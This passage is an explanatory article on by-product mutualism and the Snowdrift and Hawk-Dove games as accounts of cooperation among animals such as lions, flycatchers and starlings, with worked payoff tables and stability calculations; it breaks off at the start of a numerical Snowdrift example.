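# By-product mutualism and Snowdrift games as explanations of cooperation in animal and human groups

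## Cooperation, payoffs and the four basic games

By-product mutualism and the Snowdrift game, which come from behavioural ecology and game theory, are two explanations of why individuals cooperate when they are unrelated and do not reciprocate. In by-product mutualism, each individual does what is best for itself whatever its partner does, and the partner benefits as a side effect. In a Snowdrift game, each individual would do the work alone if it had to, but would rather leave it to the other. Researchers apply both ideas to animals that hunt or defend themselves together and to people who work in teams.

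When one lioness begins to stalk a herd of zebra, another sometimes joins her, which uses energy and risks a kick, and sometimes stays behind and walks over only if there is a carcass. Scheel and Packer (1991), in *Group hunting behaviour of lions*, measured who took part in 64 communal hunts and found that lions held back more often when the prey looked easy to catch. Scientific American's *Divided We Fall* (1997) described lions as cooperating only when it serves their own interest.

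The second lioness may not need a special reason to join the hunt. If her help raises the chance of a kill so much that her own extra meat outweighs her effort, natural selection favours joining for the same reason that it favours drinking when thirsty. *The Limits of Our Explanation*, an essay on cooperation in bacteria, makes the general point that a behaviour is no puzzle when it straightforwardly benefits the individual performing it. Joining becomes puzzling when she would do better by staying put, which may depend on what the other lioness is doing.

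### Cooperation, payoffs and stability

From here on, to cooperate means to contribute to a joint outcome, and to defect means to withhold that contribution. A free-rider is a defector who still shares the outcome. Some biologists reject this broad usage. *The evolution of cheating in viruses* reserves "cooperation" for acts that natural selection maintains because they benefit another individual, which rules out by-products. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* applies the word to any behaviour that benefits someone else, and notes that the literature sometimes divides such behaviour into mutualistic and costly kinds. The broad usage is more practical here because someone watching a hunt can see whether a lioness joined, but not why selection maintains joining.

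Biologists count payoffs in fitness, which is roughly an individual's reproductive output over its life. They usually measure meat, energy or safety instead, because they cannot trace the effect of one hunt on the number of descendants. With two players and two actions, four payoffs describe the game. A player gets R (the "reward") when both cooperate, S (the "sucker's payoff") when it alone cooperates, T (the "temptation") when it alone defects, and P (the "punishment") when both defect. The names come from the Prisoner's Dilemma and fit the other games rather badly. For example, two lionesses that both stay out of a hunt get P, although neither is punishing the other.

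When the best action depends on what others do, the success of a strategy depends on how common it is. Biologists call this frequency dependence, and it means that they cannot find the outcome of evolution by ranking strategies once and for all. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the standard tool for the problem in 1973, the evolutionarily stable strategy or ESS: a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can invade. Write W(x′, x\*) for the fitness of a rare mutant x′ in a population where almost everyone plays x\*. In the formulation that Leimar and McNamara (2023) give in *Game theory in biology*, x\* is an ESS if every mutant x′ meets both of these conditions:

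- W(x′, x\*) ≤ W(x\*, x\*), so the mutant does no better than the residents;
- if the two are equal, W(x′, x′) < W(x\*, x′), so the mutant does worse once it starts to meet its own kind.

Cooperation is an ESS if R exceeds T, or if R equals T and S exceeds P. Defection is an ESS if P exceeds S, or if P equals S and T exceeds R.

Stability carries no promise of a good result. A game is a social dilemma when its stable outcome pays everyone less than full cooperation would. (Some theorists use the term more loosely, for any game in which cooperators do better together than defectors do together but a defector always outdoes the cooperator it is paired with.)

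### A map from two questions

Two comparisons are enough to sort the games. The first is whether cooperating yields more than defecting when the partner cooperates (R > T), and the second is whether it yields more when the partner defects (S > P).

| | S exceeds P | P exceeds S |
|---|---|---|
| **R exceeds T** | Harmony game (by-product mutualism) | Stag Hunt |
| **T exceeds R** | Snowdrift game (Hawk-Dove) | Prisoner's Dilemma |

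*Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Hauert, Michor and colleagues, 2006) lists the same four games as full rankings of the payoffs. *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (Király, Varga and Garay, 2026) plots them on a plane, with one payoff difference along each axis. It also compares R with P, which the two questions leave out. When defection is the better choice whatever the partner does, there is a dilemma only if R exceeds P. If two defectors do better than two cooperators, each player's interest already agrees with the pair's, and defecting is best for everyone.

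The hunt can produce all four games. Suppose that each lioness's share of a kill is worth 10, that hunting lowers the hunter's payoff by 3, that both eat from any carcass, and that there is no kill if neither hunts. Let p₁ be the chance of a kill with one hunter and p₂ the chance with two. Then R = 10p₂ − 3, S = 10p₁ − 3, T = 10p₁ and P = 0. A lioness does better by joining an active partner if the second hunter raises the chance of a kill by more than 0.3. If her partner does not hunt, she does better by hunting alone when p₁ is above 0.3. These numbers are illustrative. Each table below gives the payoff to the lioness whose action labels the row.

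Start with prey that one hunter catches 40% of the time and two catch 80% of the time.

| Harmony game | Partner joins | Partner holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Joins | 5 | 1 |
| Holds back | 4 | 0 |

Joining is the better reply in both columns, so the stable outcome is that everyone joins. This is by-product mutualism in the strict sense. When only one lioness hunts, the idle one gets 4 and the hunter gets 1, but the idle one would have got 5 by joining. An observer who compares only the 4 and the 1 could mistake this for exploitation. As Hauert and colleagues note, a defector can be better off than its partner and still lose by defecting. The outcome depends on how each lioness's own two options compare, not on the gap between her payoff and her companion's.

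If a single hunter instead succeeds 60% of the time, and two still succeed 80% of the time, the second hunter adds only 0.2, which is too little to cover her costs.

| Snowdrift game | Partner joins | Partner holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Joins | 5 | 3 |
| Holds back | 6 | 0 |

In the Snowdrift game, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. The name comes from a story about two drivers on either side of a snowdrift, each hoping the other will shovel. The stable outcome in a large population is a mixture, and with these payoffs three quarters of the choices are to join. Joining and holding back then both earn 4.5 on average. Everyone would earn 5 if all joined, so the game is a mild social dilemma. The Hawk-Dove game, a model of fights over a resource, has the same payoff order.

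Some prey is nearly impossible for one hunter. With a 10% chance alone and 80% together, the payoffs become these:

| Stag Hunt | Partner joins | Partner holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Joins | 5 | −2 |
| Holds back | 1 | 0 |

In the Stag Hunt, each player does best by matching the partner, so the two stable outcomes are everyone joining and nobody joining. Joining spreads if more than a third of the population joins initially, and dies out if less than a third does. The game is named after a scene in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse* of 1755, retold in a John Templeton Foundation feature, in which a hunter in a party stalking a stag leaves the hunt to catch a hare and cares little that his companions lose their prey.

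Finally, let the prey be hard for anyone, at 20% for one hunter and 40% for two.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner joins | Partner holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Joins | 1 | −1 |
| Holds back | 2 | 0 |

Holding back gives the higher payoff in both columns, so the stable outcome is that neither player hunts and both get 0, although each would get 1 if both hunted. Textbooks usually write this game in a more extreme form, in which a cooperator bears a cost c and the whole benefit b goes to the partner, so that T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, with b > c.

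Mutual hunting yields 5 in three of the four tables, so a successful joint hunt does not show which game two lionesses are playing. To identify the game, one also has to know what each lioness would have got by acting differently.

The game a species plays can also change. Király and colleagues built a simple model, loosely inspired by lions, in which two predators attack a herd and each either stalks cautiously or chases openly at greater cost. In their worked example, bigger predators catch disproportionately bigger prey, and a failed hunter can eat what a successful one leaves. Very small predators do best by stalking. Somewhat larger ones face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both stalk although both would gain if both chased. The game becomes Hawk-Dove once a carcass holds more than its killer can eat, and chasing becomes the only ESS once a carcass can feed two. Király and colleagues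 call this last stage a harmony game, but R equals T on their numbers, so chasing is an ESS only because it meets the tie-breaking condition in the definition. They chose the parameters arbitrarily, so the example shows that such a path is possible but is not evidence about real lions.

### Why one game dominated

The single-encounter Prisoner's Dilemma rules out cooperation, so biologists looked for explanations outside the encounter, and two became standard.

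Kin selection is William Hamilton's idea that a gene for helping relatives can spread because those relatives are likely to carry copies of it. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* states his rule as rb − c > 0, where c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains and r is their genetic relatedness. For full sisters r is one half, so selection favors a lioness giving up 3 units of fitness if her sister gains more than 6.

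Reciprocity, which Robert Trivers proposed in 1971, can work between unrelated individuals. An individual makes a sacrifice to help another now because the recipient may return the favour later. Reciprocity in the strict sense requires a real temptation to take the help and give nothing back, and the exchange continues because partners stop helping cheats.

Robert Axelrod and Hamilton tied reciprocity to the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1981. Axelrod had invited scientists to submit strategies for computer tournaments in which pairs played the game over many rounds. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, won both tournaments. The result appealed to theorists because it was simple, seemed to apply to both birds and statesmen, and gave them a great deal to work on. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli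 and Hauert, 2005) also gives a sound methodological reason for favouring the Prisoner's Dilemma. The basic game produces no cooperation, so any addition that produces it is a mechanism that promotes cooperation. The Snowdrift game offers no such clean baseline. Biologists knew it well as a model of fighting, called Hawk-Dove, but used it much less as a model of helping.

None of this shows that animals face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Leimar and McNamara observe that the 1981 article mentioned a strikingly wide range of species but gave no specific evidence, and they suspect that its influence came more from what it alluded to than from what it demonstrated. Even Trivers's animal examples turn out not to be Prisoner's Dilemmas. One concerned large fish that refrain from eating the smaller fish that clean them. A client fish may spare its cleaner simply because it will need cleaning again, which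 would explain its restraint without any withdrawal of help in response to cheating.

Tit for tat also had a theoretical problem, because it is not an ESS. In a population of tit-for-tat players, an individual that always cooperates does exactly as well as everyone else, against both tit-for-tat players and other unconditional cooperators, so the tie-breaking condition fails. This is arguably a minor problem, since theorists have found many strategies that are stable in the repeated game once players sometimes make mistakes. Leimar and McNamara see a more serious problem, which is that real animals may not play anything like the repeated game. For example, real partners can leave. Sticklebacks approaching a predator in pairs were once a leading example of tit for tat, but biologists still dispute whether their payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

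Field evidence for reciprocity has also been scarcer than theory led people to expect. Clutton-Brock (2009), in *Cooperation between non-kin in animal societies*, judged firm evidence rare and thought many supposed cases were probably mutualism or manipulation. By the time of Carter's *The reciprocity controversy* (2014), most reviews had concluded that reciprocity was absent or very rare outside humans. In André and Nolfi's *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), reciprocity could evolve in simulated robots if it required very few mutations, as game theorists usually assume, but not if it required many.

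Some researchers dispute the view that only humans reciprocate, and they have data that are hard to reconcile with it. In *Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help*, female rats coordinated more often and more quickly with partners that had earlier freed them from a confinement tube and then worked with them than with partners that had done neither. Nobody has established how much such exchanges matter to rats in the wild.

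Even if reciprocity is rare, that does not show that animals are playing one of the other three games. Showing that requires knowing the payoffs, which Hauert, in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, concedes are largely unresolved for the field's favourite examples. One of his cases is the meerkat that stands guard while its group forages. In the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma, the whole benefit of helping goes to the partner, but a sentinel that spots a predator first also gets a head start to shelter. If that head start is worth more than the foraging time the meerkat gives up, S exceeds P, and the meerkat is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

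## Deciding whether a benefit is a by-product

When a sentinel meerkat bolts for shelter, the meerkats feeding below it get a warning. If the sentinel was keeping watch to protect itself, the warning is a by-product benefit, a gain to others from an act that the actor performs for its own benefit, without losing anything more by helping them. If the sentinel also gives an alarm call that it would not give if it were alone, the call needs a further explanation.

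In 1975, Mary Jane West-Eberhard described cooperation based entirely on by-product benefits. She wrote that it is maintained by "ordinary selfish behaviour incidentally benefiting neighbours", as quoted by Leimar and McNamara. Jerram Brown named it by-product mutualism in 1983. His typical cases were things an animal has to do whether or not it has company, such as finding food. In 1986, Richard Connor added pseudo-reciprocity, in which animals give something up to get more by-product benefits from others. In *The Benefits of Mutualism* (1995), he fitted both ideas into a general classification that covers cooperation within and between species.

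### Three ways to benefit from another animal

Connor's classification starts with a one-way benefit from A to B. The benefit can be a by-product of something A does for itself. It can be an investment, where A takes a loss to benefit B and selection favours this because the return tends to be larger than the loss. The return may come through shared genes, B's later help or B's own selfish acts. Or the benefit can be purloined, meaning that B takes it at A's expense, as a parasite or predator does.

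In a mutualism both parties gain, so Connor combined the three mechanisms in pairs.

| One party receives | The other receives | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | By-product | By-product mutualism | Cormorants driving fish together |
| By-product | Investment | Pseudo-reciprocity | A cliff swallow calling others to an insect swarm |
| Investment | Investment | Reciprocity | Pied flycatchers helping neighbours that helped them (disputed) |
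| By-product | Purloined benefit | None | Oropendolas with cowbird chicks in their nests |
| Investment | Purloined benefit | None | Algae that damselfish farm and eat |
| Purloined benefit | Purloined benefit | None | No known case |

By-product mutualism can involve close coordination. Cormorants catch more when they advance on a shoal together. Observers once saw five killer whales swim in tight formation towards a seal on an ice floe, raising a wave that washed the seal into the water. Connor counts both cases as exchanges of by-products, because each animal coordinates with the others to feed itself.

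The swallow's call is different because the bird could eat without calling. Insect swarms are short-lived, and the birds that respond to the call help the caller keep track of the swarm just by feeding, so the caller can feed for longer. Unlike partners in reciprocity, who are tempted to cheat, neither the caller nor its followers would gain by cheating, because a follower that refused to feed would go hungry and a caller that kept quiet would lose its followers.

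The fourth row of the table shows that a benefit can depend on circumstances. Cowbirds lay their eggs in the nests of oropendolas, which are tropical relatives. The cowbird chicks take food meant for the host's young, but they also eat botfly larvae off their nestmates. Where botflies are common, the hosts gain more than they lose and tolerate cowbird eggs. Botflies are scarce near the nests of certain wasps and bees, so cowbirds are only parasites there, and the hosts discriminate against their eggs.

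### Joining a flock

The simplest by-product benefit is safety in numbers. Suppose that a hawk takes one bird per attack and picks it at random. A lone bird is certain to be taken in an attack, but if it joins a flock of nine, its risk falls to 10%. The nine birds already there also gain, since their risk falls from about 11% to 10%. The newcomer gives up nothing to provide this benefit and would have joined even if the others gained nothing. The nine stop gaining only if the larger flock attracts at least 11% more attacks.

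Biologists often discuss safety in groups as the "selfish herd", a term from a 1971 essay by William Hamilton. Hamilton imagined frogs sitting around the edge of a pond while a snake surfaces at random and eats the nearest one. A frog can make itself safer by jumping into a narrow gap between two others. But the snake still eats one frog per visit, so the total risk to the other frogs rises by as much as the jumping frog's risk falls. A bird that joins a flock lowers the risk to the birds already in it, whereas one that pushes from the edge to the middle lowers its own risk by raising the risk to those it leaves outside. In Connor's terms, safety from pushing inwards is closer to a purloined benefit than to a by-product.

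Real herds probably involve some of each. In *Why mutual helping in most natural systems is neither conflict-free nor based on maximal conflict*, Bshary, Zuberbühler and van Schaik give the example of seals, which swim closer together when crossing water with great white sharks. They think this benefits both the seal that closes the gap and its neighbour. That is true if bunching reduces the sharks' catch or moves the danger to seals elsewhere, but a closer formation does not by itself show that every seal in it is safer.

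Connor also requires that at least one party have a trait that evolved for obtaining the benefit, although an attraction to other animals is enough. Flocking therefore qualifies, but two plants that happen to grow side by side, one leaking nutrients and the other providing thorns, do not.

### What the payoffs must look like

In 1992, Michael Mesterton-Gibbons and Lee Dugatkin modeled by-product mutualism using a game they called the cooperator's dilemma, which is more general than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two animals do best as a pair if both cooperate, but whether either would gain by defecting depends on the case. If either would gain, cooperation needs something like reciprocity to support it; otherwise, by-product mutualism is enough.

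Defecting may not benefit the defector because the environment is harsh, which is the common-enemy hypothesis. It may also not benefit the defector because of what Mesterton-Gibbons and Dugatkin called the boomerang effect, in which a defector cannot be sure that the harm from its defection will fall on somebody else. For example, two birds might feed side by side, each able to give up 1 unit of food to watch for hawks. If one stops watching, the chance that a hawk catches one of the pair rises by 10 percentage points, and the captured bird loses the equivalent of 40 units. If the hawk is equally likely to take either bird, the one that stopped watching loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 units on average and saves only 1. But if that bird is feeding under a bush where the hawk cannot reach it, it loses nothing by defecting and does better not to watch.

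This calculation compares R with T, because it assumes that the partner is still watching. Some authors make only that comparison. In Connor's example, the caterpillars of lycaenid butterflies feed ants a sugary secretion, and the ants guard them against wasps and other enemies. Connor doubted other biologists' suggestion that the two were playing something like a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because a caterpillar that stopped feeding its ants would lose its guards, and ants that stopped guarding would lose their food. He concluded that R exceeds T. But ants presumably gain little by guarding a caterpillar that gives them nothing. In that case P exceeds S for the ants, and their payoffs are those of a Stag Hunt.

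Bshary and Bronstein (2004) set a stricter condition in *Game Structures in Mutualistic Interactions*. They call cooperative behaviour selfish if it raises the actor's fitness whatever the partner does, so S must exceed P as well. Experimenters used the same condition with captive blue jays. Bshary and Bronstein contrast selfish cooperation with pseudo-reciprocity, in which returning a benefit benefits the actor only if the partner's investment is above some critical level.

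The two definitions differ most over how cooperation gets started. When R exceeds T and S exceeds P, a single cooperator among defectors does better than they do, so cooperation can spread even when it is rare. When only R exceeds T, a rare cooperator does worse than the defectors. In the earlier example of prey that is nearly impossible for one hunter to catch, a lioness who hunted while the others stayed idle got −2 and they got 0. Finding that R exceeds T in a population where everyone already cooperates therefore explains why cooperation lasts, but not how it began.

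### Checks that an observer can make

Biologists can seldom measure all four payoffs, but they can watch what an animal does when one of the possible reasons for helping is absent.

A test of whether a benefit is a by-product should check whether an animal still acts when a companion does nothing and then shares the benefit. The most obvious test, whether the animal acts when alone, can mislead because a lone animal keeps the whole benefit. Suppose that one lioness catches her prey 20% of the time, a hunt uses 3 units of energy, and a carcass contains two shares worth 10 units each. If she is alone, she can eat both shares, so hunting earns her 0.2 × 20 − 3 = 1 unit on average and she should hunt. If an idle companion takes half, hunting earns her 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1 and she should not hunt. A lioness who hunts when alone may therefore still be in a Prisoner's Dilemma when she has company.

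If an animal hunts while her companion is idle, and the meat repays her effort, the payoff for cooperating alone (S) exceeds the payoff when neither cooperates (P). This rules out the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, but not by-product mutualism or the Snowdrift game. To tell these two apart, an observer must see whether she keeps working when her companion works too. If she will not hunt while her companion is idle, this rules out by-product mutualism in the strict sense but not in the looser sense, since one killer whale may be unable to raise a wave that five can.

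The same check can separate the part of a behaviour that is a by-product from the part that is not. Hornbills follow dwarf mongooses and eat the prey that the mongooses disturb, and the mongooses benefit from the hornbills' reactions to birds of prey. When a raptor hunts both species, a hornbill may react simply to save itself. But hornbills foraging with mongooses also warn of raptors that hunt mongooses and never hornbills, and they ignore raptors that hunt neither. Connor treats the additional warnings as an investment, because they protect the animals that flush out the hornbill's food.

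A second check is whether animals help non-relatives. Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, used 20 years of records on superb starlings in Kenya, which live in groups of 7 to 60 and help to feed and defend other birds' chicks. The starlings favoured relatives, and an increase of one standard deviation in kinship went with a 76% higher rate of helping. Yet among birds still living in the group where they were born, 55% of the females' helping and 62% of the males' went to non-relatives. A lack of relatives to help does not fully explain this, because when relatives' and non-relatives' nests were available on the same day, the average chance that a bird helped at a non-relative's nest was still 39%.

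Figures like these rule out kin selection as the whole explanation, unless the birds often mistake strangers for family, but it could still be part of the explanation. A strong preference for relatives would not rule out by-products either, because the same act can benefit both a bird and its relatives. Kin selection cannot explain cooperation between partners of different species.

The third check is whether an animal keeps helping partners that never help in return. Carter describes a version of this test by Krams and colleagues, who studied pied flycatchers. These birds mob owls that come near their nests, and their neighbours often join in. The researchers worked with sets of three nest boxes, equally far apart, with a breeding pair in each. They put a fake owl by the first pair's box, leaving one neighbouring pair free to help and holding the other captive. Then they put owls by both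 neighbours' boxes at once. In 30 of 32 trials, the first pair went to the neighbours that had helped it.

This was a test of reciprocity because both neighbours now faced an owl and differed mainly in what they had done earlier. An animal in a Stag Hunt also bases its decision to help on its partner's behaviour, but on what the partner is doing now. An experiment that varies only the partner's present behaviour therefore cannot distinguish reciprocity from a Stag Hunt.

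In the first experiment, with boxes about 50 metres apart, flycatchers helped only pairs that had helped them, and they did the same at 69 to 84 metres. At 20 to 24 metres, they helped their neighbours whether or not those neighbours had helped before, which counts against reciprocity at that distance. Carter's explanation is that an owl close by is worth driving off in any case, so the neighbours' benefit is incidental, whereas joining a distant mob is worthwhile only if the neighbours return the help.

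Conditional help is evidence against a pure by-product only if the partner's past behaviour is unrelated to what the helper would gain by helping now. Connor later suggested that the flycatchers might be avoiding a nest with parasites. A further experiment compared neighbours that seemed to be at home but unwilling to help with neighbours that had clearly been away. Researchers made missing pairs seem to be at home by playing their alarm calls. Flycatchers later helped the apparently unwilling pairs in 2 of 20 cases and the clearly absent pairs in 20 of 21. This fits reciprocity very well, but it does not entirely rule out Connor's explanation, because a pair that calls but does not come could also seem to be in poor condition.

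Earl and colleagues looked for reciprocal help over the starlings' whole lifetimes, since many birds switch back and forth between breeding and helping. They found it in 142 of the 528 pairs in which they could have detected it. After allowing for kinship, the rate of helping was 169% higher in pairs that reciprocated than in pairs that did not. The researchers also considered pseudo-reciprocity, in which birds would help in order to enlarge their group and so make everyone in it safer. This predicts help for group members in general, but the starlings preferred to help particular unrelated companions, more strongly than in any of 5,000 random reshuffles of the records. By-products may still play a part, since Earl and colleagues note that they can exist alongside reciprocal help in long-term relationships.

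Mutual gain does not establish reciprocity, though it is often taken to, because by-product mutualism and pseudo-reciprocity also benefit both sides. Apparent punishment can be misleading too. Yucca moths lay their eggs in yucca flowers, where the larvae eat some of the seeds, and the plant may abort the flowers that hold the most eggs. Connor thinks it more likely that the plant is putting limited resources into the fruits that will yield the most seeds than that it is retaliating against the moths, since it would do the same if the damage had some other cause. Bergstrom, Bronstein and colleagues (2003), in *Group Report*, a workshop's review of mutualism between species, found that few supposed cases of reciprocity had held up under closer scrutiny.

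Biologists can also be too quick to dismiss reciprocity. Clutton-Brock objected that no study had shown that helping caused a net loss of fitness at the time. Carter considers this demand almost impossible to meet, because reciprocity functions to keep helpers from ending up with a loss. He also points out that critics had dismissed evidence that helpers lost energy and faced greater danger. A fairer test, used in the flycatcher experiments, is whether help depends on the partner's past behavior when other circumstances are alike.

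### Whether pseudo-reciprocity is a useful category

Mesterton-Gibbons and Dugatkin divided cooperation among unrelated animals into group-selected behaviour, reciprocity and by-product mutualism. They regarded pseudo-reciprocity as by-product mutualism in which one animal acts before the other, and in 1997 they called a separate category for it an unnecessary complication. They wanted to find out whether animals keep track of favours, and their objection is reasonable for that purpose. A swallow that calls others to food is not keeping track of favours, and neither the caller nor its followers would profit from cheating.

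Connor replied that the 1992 version of their scheme confuses feeding, which is ordinary selfish behaviour, with calling, an extra act that benefits the caller only because of how other birds respond. Bergstrom and colleagues raise a similar problem about nectar. A plant uses resources to make nectar, which primarily benefits other organisms, so by-products alone cannot explain why plants make it. Their review reports a proposal by Leimar and Connor that pseudo-reciprocity should replace reciprocity as the main explanation of investment in non-relatives.

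Connor's argument is stronger when the question is why a signal or a secretion evolved. His distinction also leads to predictions that the merged category does not. If the call is an investment, a swallow should call less when no other swallow is within earshot or when a swarm will be gone before followers could help, though its feeding need not change in either case.

It is harder to classify a benefit as a by-product in long-running partnerships. Carter defines pseudo-reciprocity as unconditional investment that brings an inevitable return, with no cheating and no enforcement, but returns vary and investors often respond to the variation. Bshary and colleagues argue that pure by-product helping is unstable for this reason. If some partners happen to provide slightly larger by-products than others, selection will favour animals that choose those partners. Partners then benefit from investing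 in being chosen, and choosers benefit from monitoring what they get. Bshary and colleagues expect many partnerships to fall between by-product mutualism and the Prisoner's Dilemma, with some but not maximal conflict of interest.

### Whether a by-product counts as cooperation

Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner argued in 2007 for the narrow usage mentioned earlier, in which an act counts as cooperation only if selection favours it for its benefit to the recipient. Without some such restriction, we would have to say that an elephant cooperates with the beetles that feed on its dung, which would be odd. Their definition includes the swallow's call but excludes joining a flock for safety.

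Taborsky (2007), in *Cooperation built the Tower of Babel*, objected to giving the everyday word "cooperation" a technical meaning. A three-year-old who helps with the washing-up probably has no effect on anyone's fitness, but Taborsky still considered her to be cooperating. He proposed that "cooperation" should simply mean acting together, and that "mutualism" should refer to acts that benefit both the actor and its partner.

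Taborsky also wanted to abandon the term "by-product mutualism". Other biologists had restricted it to cases in which partners invest nothing in each other, and he took this to exclude any coordination. Two lions chasing the same prey always adjust to each other's movements, so on that reading they would never qualify. He argued that selection acts on the total cost of the hunt, which may well be lower for a lion with a companion even if coordinating takes some effort. He added that it is extremely difficult to show that a partner's presence has no effect on an animal's costs.

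Both objections are fair against a definition that rules out every cost of coordination, but they are weaker against one based on payoffs. The first no longer applies, because R, S, T and P already include the cost of coordinating. The second becomes a more ordinary measurement problem, since the observer has to find out whether joining yields a higher payoff than holding back, but does not have to prove that the partner did not affect the costs.

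Other researchers have kept incidental benefits within the study of cooperation. In a 2010 review, Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein, among others, expected by-product helping and pseudo-reciprocity to be abundant in nature. Bshary and Bergmüller avoid part of the dispute by using "helping" for any behaviour that raises another individual's direct fitness (its own reproductive success). The matter is still unsettled, and *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species* (Bronstein and Sridhar, 2024) lists "acting together towards a shared goal" and "selected for its benefit to the recipient" among the many definitions in use.

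The choice between them affects how the flycatchers' mobbing is classified. If Carter is right about the effect of distance, then by West, Griffin and Gardner's definition a bird that mobs an owl at a neighbour's box 20 metres away is not cooperating, but one that does so at 70 metres is. This distinction is sensible for explaining why mobbing evolved, but much less convenient for someone recording the behaviour in a wood, who would have to run the experiments before knowing whether to call it cooperation.

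## Finding the stable mix in Hawk-Dove and Snowdrift games

The payoffs of a Snowdrift game determine how common helpers and free-riders are in the stable mixture. Biologists first calculated such a mixture for fights, to explain why animals with dangerous weapons so often settle disputes by threats and pushing.

### A contest over a resource

Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, had argued that animals hold back in fights to avoid endangering their species. George Price thought that restraint could benefit the individual, because an animal that escalates a fight may provoke its opponent to do the same. He sent *Nature* a manuscript on the idea, and John Maynard Smith, who reviewed it, thought it was much too long for the journal. Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, recounts that Maynard Smith then spent three months in Chicago working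 out a formal definition of the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Maynard Smith was surprised to learn that Price had never published, and the two wrote the 1973 paper together.

Biologists usually trace the Hawk-Dove game to Maynard Smith and Price, but Leimar and McNamara point out that this is not strictly correct. Maynard Smith and Price used a computer to compare five more complicated strategies, and concluded that the stable one was "retaliator", which fights dangerously only if its opponent does. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) presents the simpler game and its solution.

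Two animals compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk escalates until it wins or is injured, and an injury reduces its payoff by C. A Dove only displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V or losing C. Two Doves compete without injury, and each wins half the time.

| Hawk-Dove game | Opponent is a Dove | Opponent is a Hawk |
|---|---|---|
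| **Dove** | V/2 | 0 |
| **Hawk** | V | (V − C)/2 |

Suppose a share h of the population plays Hawk and animals meet at random. A Dove then earns (1 − h)V/2 on average, and a Hawk earns (1 − h)V + h(V − C)/2. These payoffs are equal when h = V/C. If the harm from an injury, C, is three times the value of the resource, V, they are equal when a third of the population plays Hawk. Hawks do better than Doves and become more common when they are rarer than that, but when they are more common, they injure each other so often that Doves do better.

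To show that this mix is an ESS, Maynard Smith and Parker considered a mutant that escalates with some other probability, h′. Both actions earn the same against residents, so the mutant ties with them and the tie-breaking condition applies. A resident earns (C/2)(V/C − h′)² more against the mutant than another mutant would. This difference is positive for every h′ other than V/C, so the mutant cannot spread.

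If V exceeds C, Hawk is the better choice against both Hawks and Doves, so everyone plays Hawk and the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death, may be an example. At most one of them can inherit the colony, so a queen that retreated would have no later chance to reproduce.

V and C can change over evolutionary time. *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* (Király, Varga and colleagues, 2024) models fighting ability as a trait that evolves along with behaviour and affects both the chance of winning an escalated fight and the cost of losing one.

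### Two drivers and a snowdrift

Hauert credits the story of the two drivers separated by a snowdrift to a 1986 book by the economist Robert Sugden. Getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the road has a labour cost of c, which is less than b. Both get home even if only one digs, but if both dig, they share the labour.

| Snowdrift game | Partner digs | Partner stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
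| **Digs** | b − c/2 | b − c |
| **Stays in the car** | b | 0 |

If a share x of drivers dig, a driver who stays in the car earns xb on average. A driver who digs earns b − c + xc/2, because all the work costs c and the partner does half of it with probability x. The two payoffs are equal when x = 1 − c/(2b − c), which is the stable share of cooperators.

Economists and political scientists often call this game Chicken, after contests in which two drivers speed towards danger and the first to swerve loses face. EvoLudo, Hauert's website of interactive tutorials, mentions the race towards a cliff in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*. Swerving corresponds to cooperating. Each driver would most like the other to swerve, but would rather swerve alone than die.

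### Why the two are one game

Write q for the share of defectors in any game with the order T, R, S, P. A cooperator earns (1 − q)R + qS on average, and a defector earns (1 − q)T + qP. The advantage of defecting is therefore

(1 − q)(T − R) − q(S − P).

Both T − R and S − P are positive in this order of payoffs. Defecting therefore has an advantage when nobody else defects, which shrinks steadily as defectors become more common and turns into a disadvantage before everyone defects. It is zero at

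q\* = (T − R) / [(T − R) + (S − P)].

Below q\* defectors increase and above it they decrease, so this is the stable share.

In the Hawk-Dove game, Dove is the cooperative choice, so T − R = V/2 and S − P = (C − V)/2, and the formula gives a Hawk share of V/C. In the Snowdrift game, T − R = c/2 and S − P = b − c, so the share of defectors is c/(2b − c). In the earlier Snowdrift hunt, T − R = 1 and S − P = 3, so a quarter of choices are to hold back.

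The two games match in their payoffs as well as in the formula. If V = c and C = 2b − c, every payoff in the Snowdrift table is the corresponding Hawk-Dove payoff plus b − c. Iyer and Killingback (2016) note in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* that adding the same amount to every payoff does not change how the strategies evolve, and that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes only the speed. Every Snowdrift game is therefore a Hawk-Dove game with V below C, and vice versa. V equals c because the resource the two drivers are contesting is the labour that one of them might avoid.

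Cooperating means holding back from a fight in Hawk-Dove, but doing work in the Snowdrift game. With no opponent, an animal could simply take the resource, but a driver alone in the snow would still have to dig. EvoLudo notes that the names Hawk-Dove and Chicken do not suggest cooperation.

The difference matters when a researcher tests a prediction by increasing the reward. In Hawk-Dove, a more valuable resource raises V and therefore the share of Hawks, whereas in Snowdrift, a more valuable journey home raises b and lowers the share of free-riders. In the translation above, b affects only C, because a driver who has more to gain by getting home also has more to lose if nobody digs. To predict whether adding food to a site will increase or reduce cooperation, a biologist therefore has to know whether the animals are dividing food that is already there or working to obtain it.

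### A stable third of free-riders

Let getting home be worth 4 and clearing the road cost 2.

| Snowdrift game, b = 4 and c = 2 | Partner digs | Partner stays in the car |
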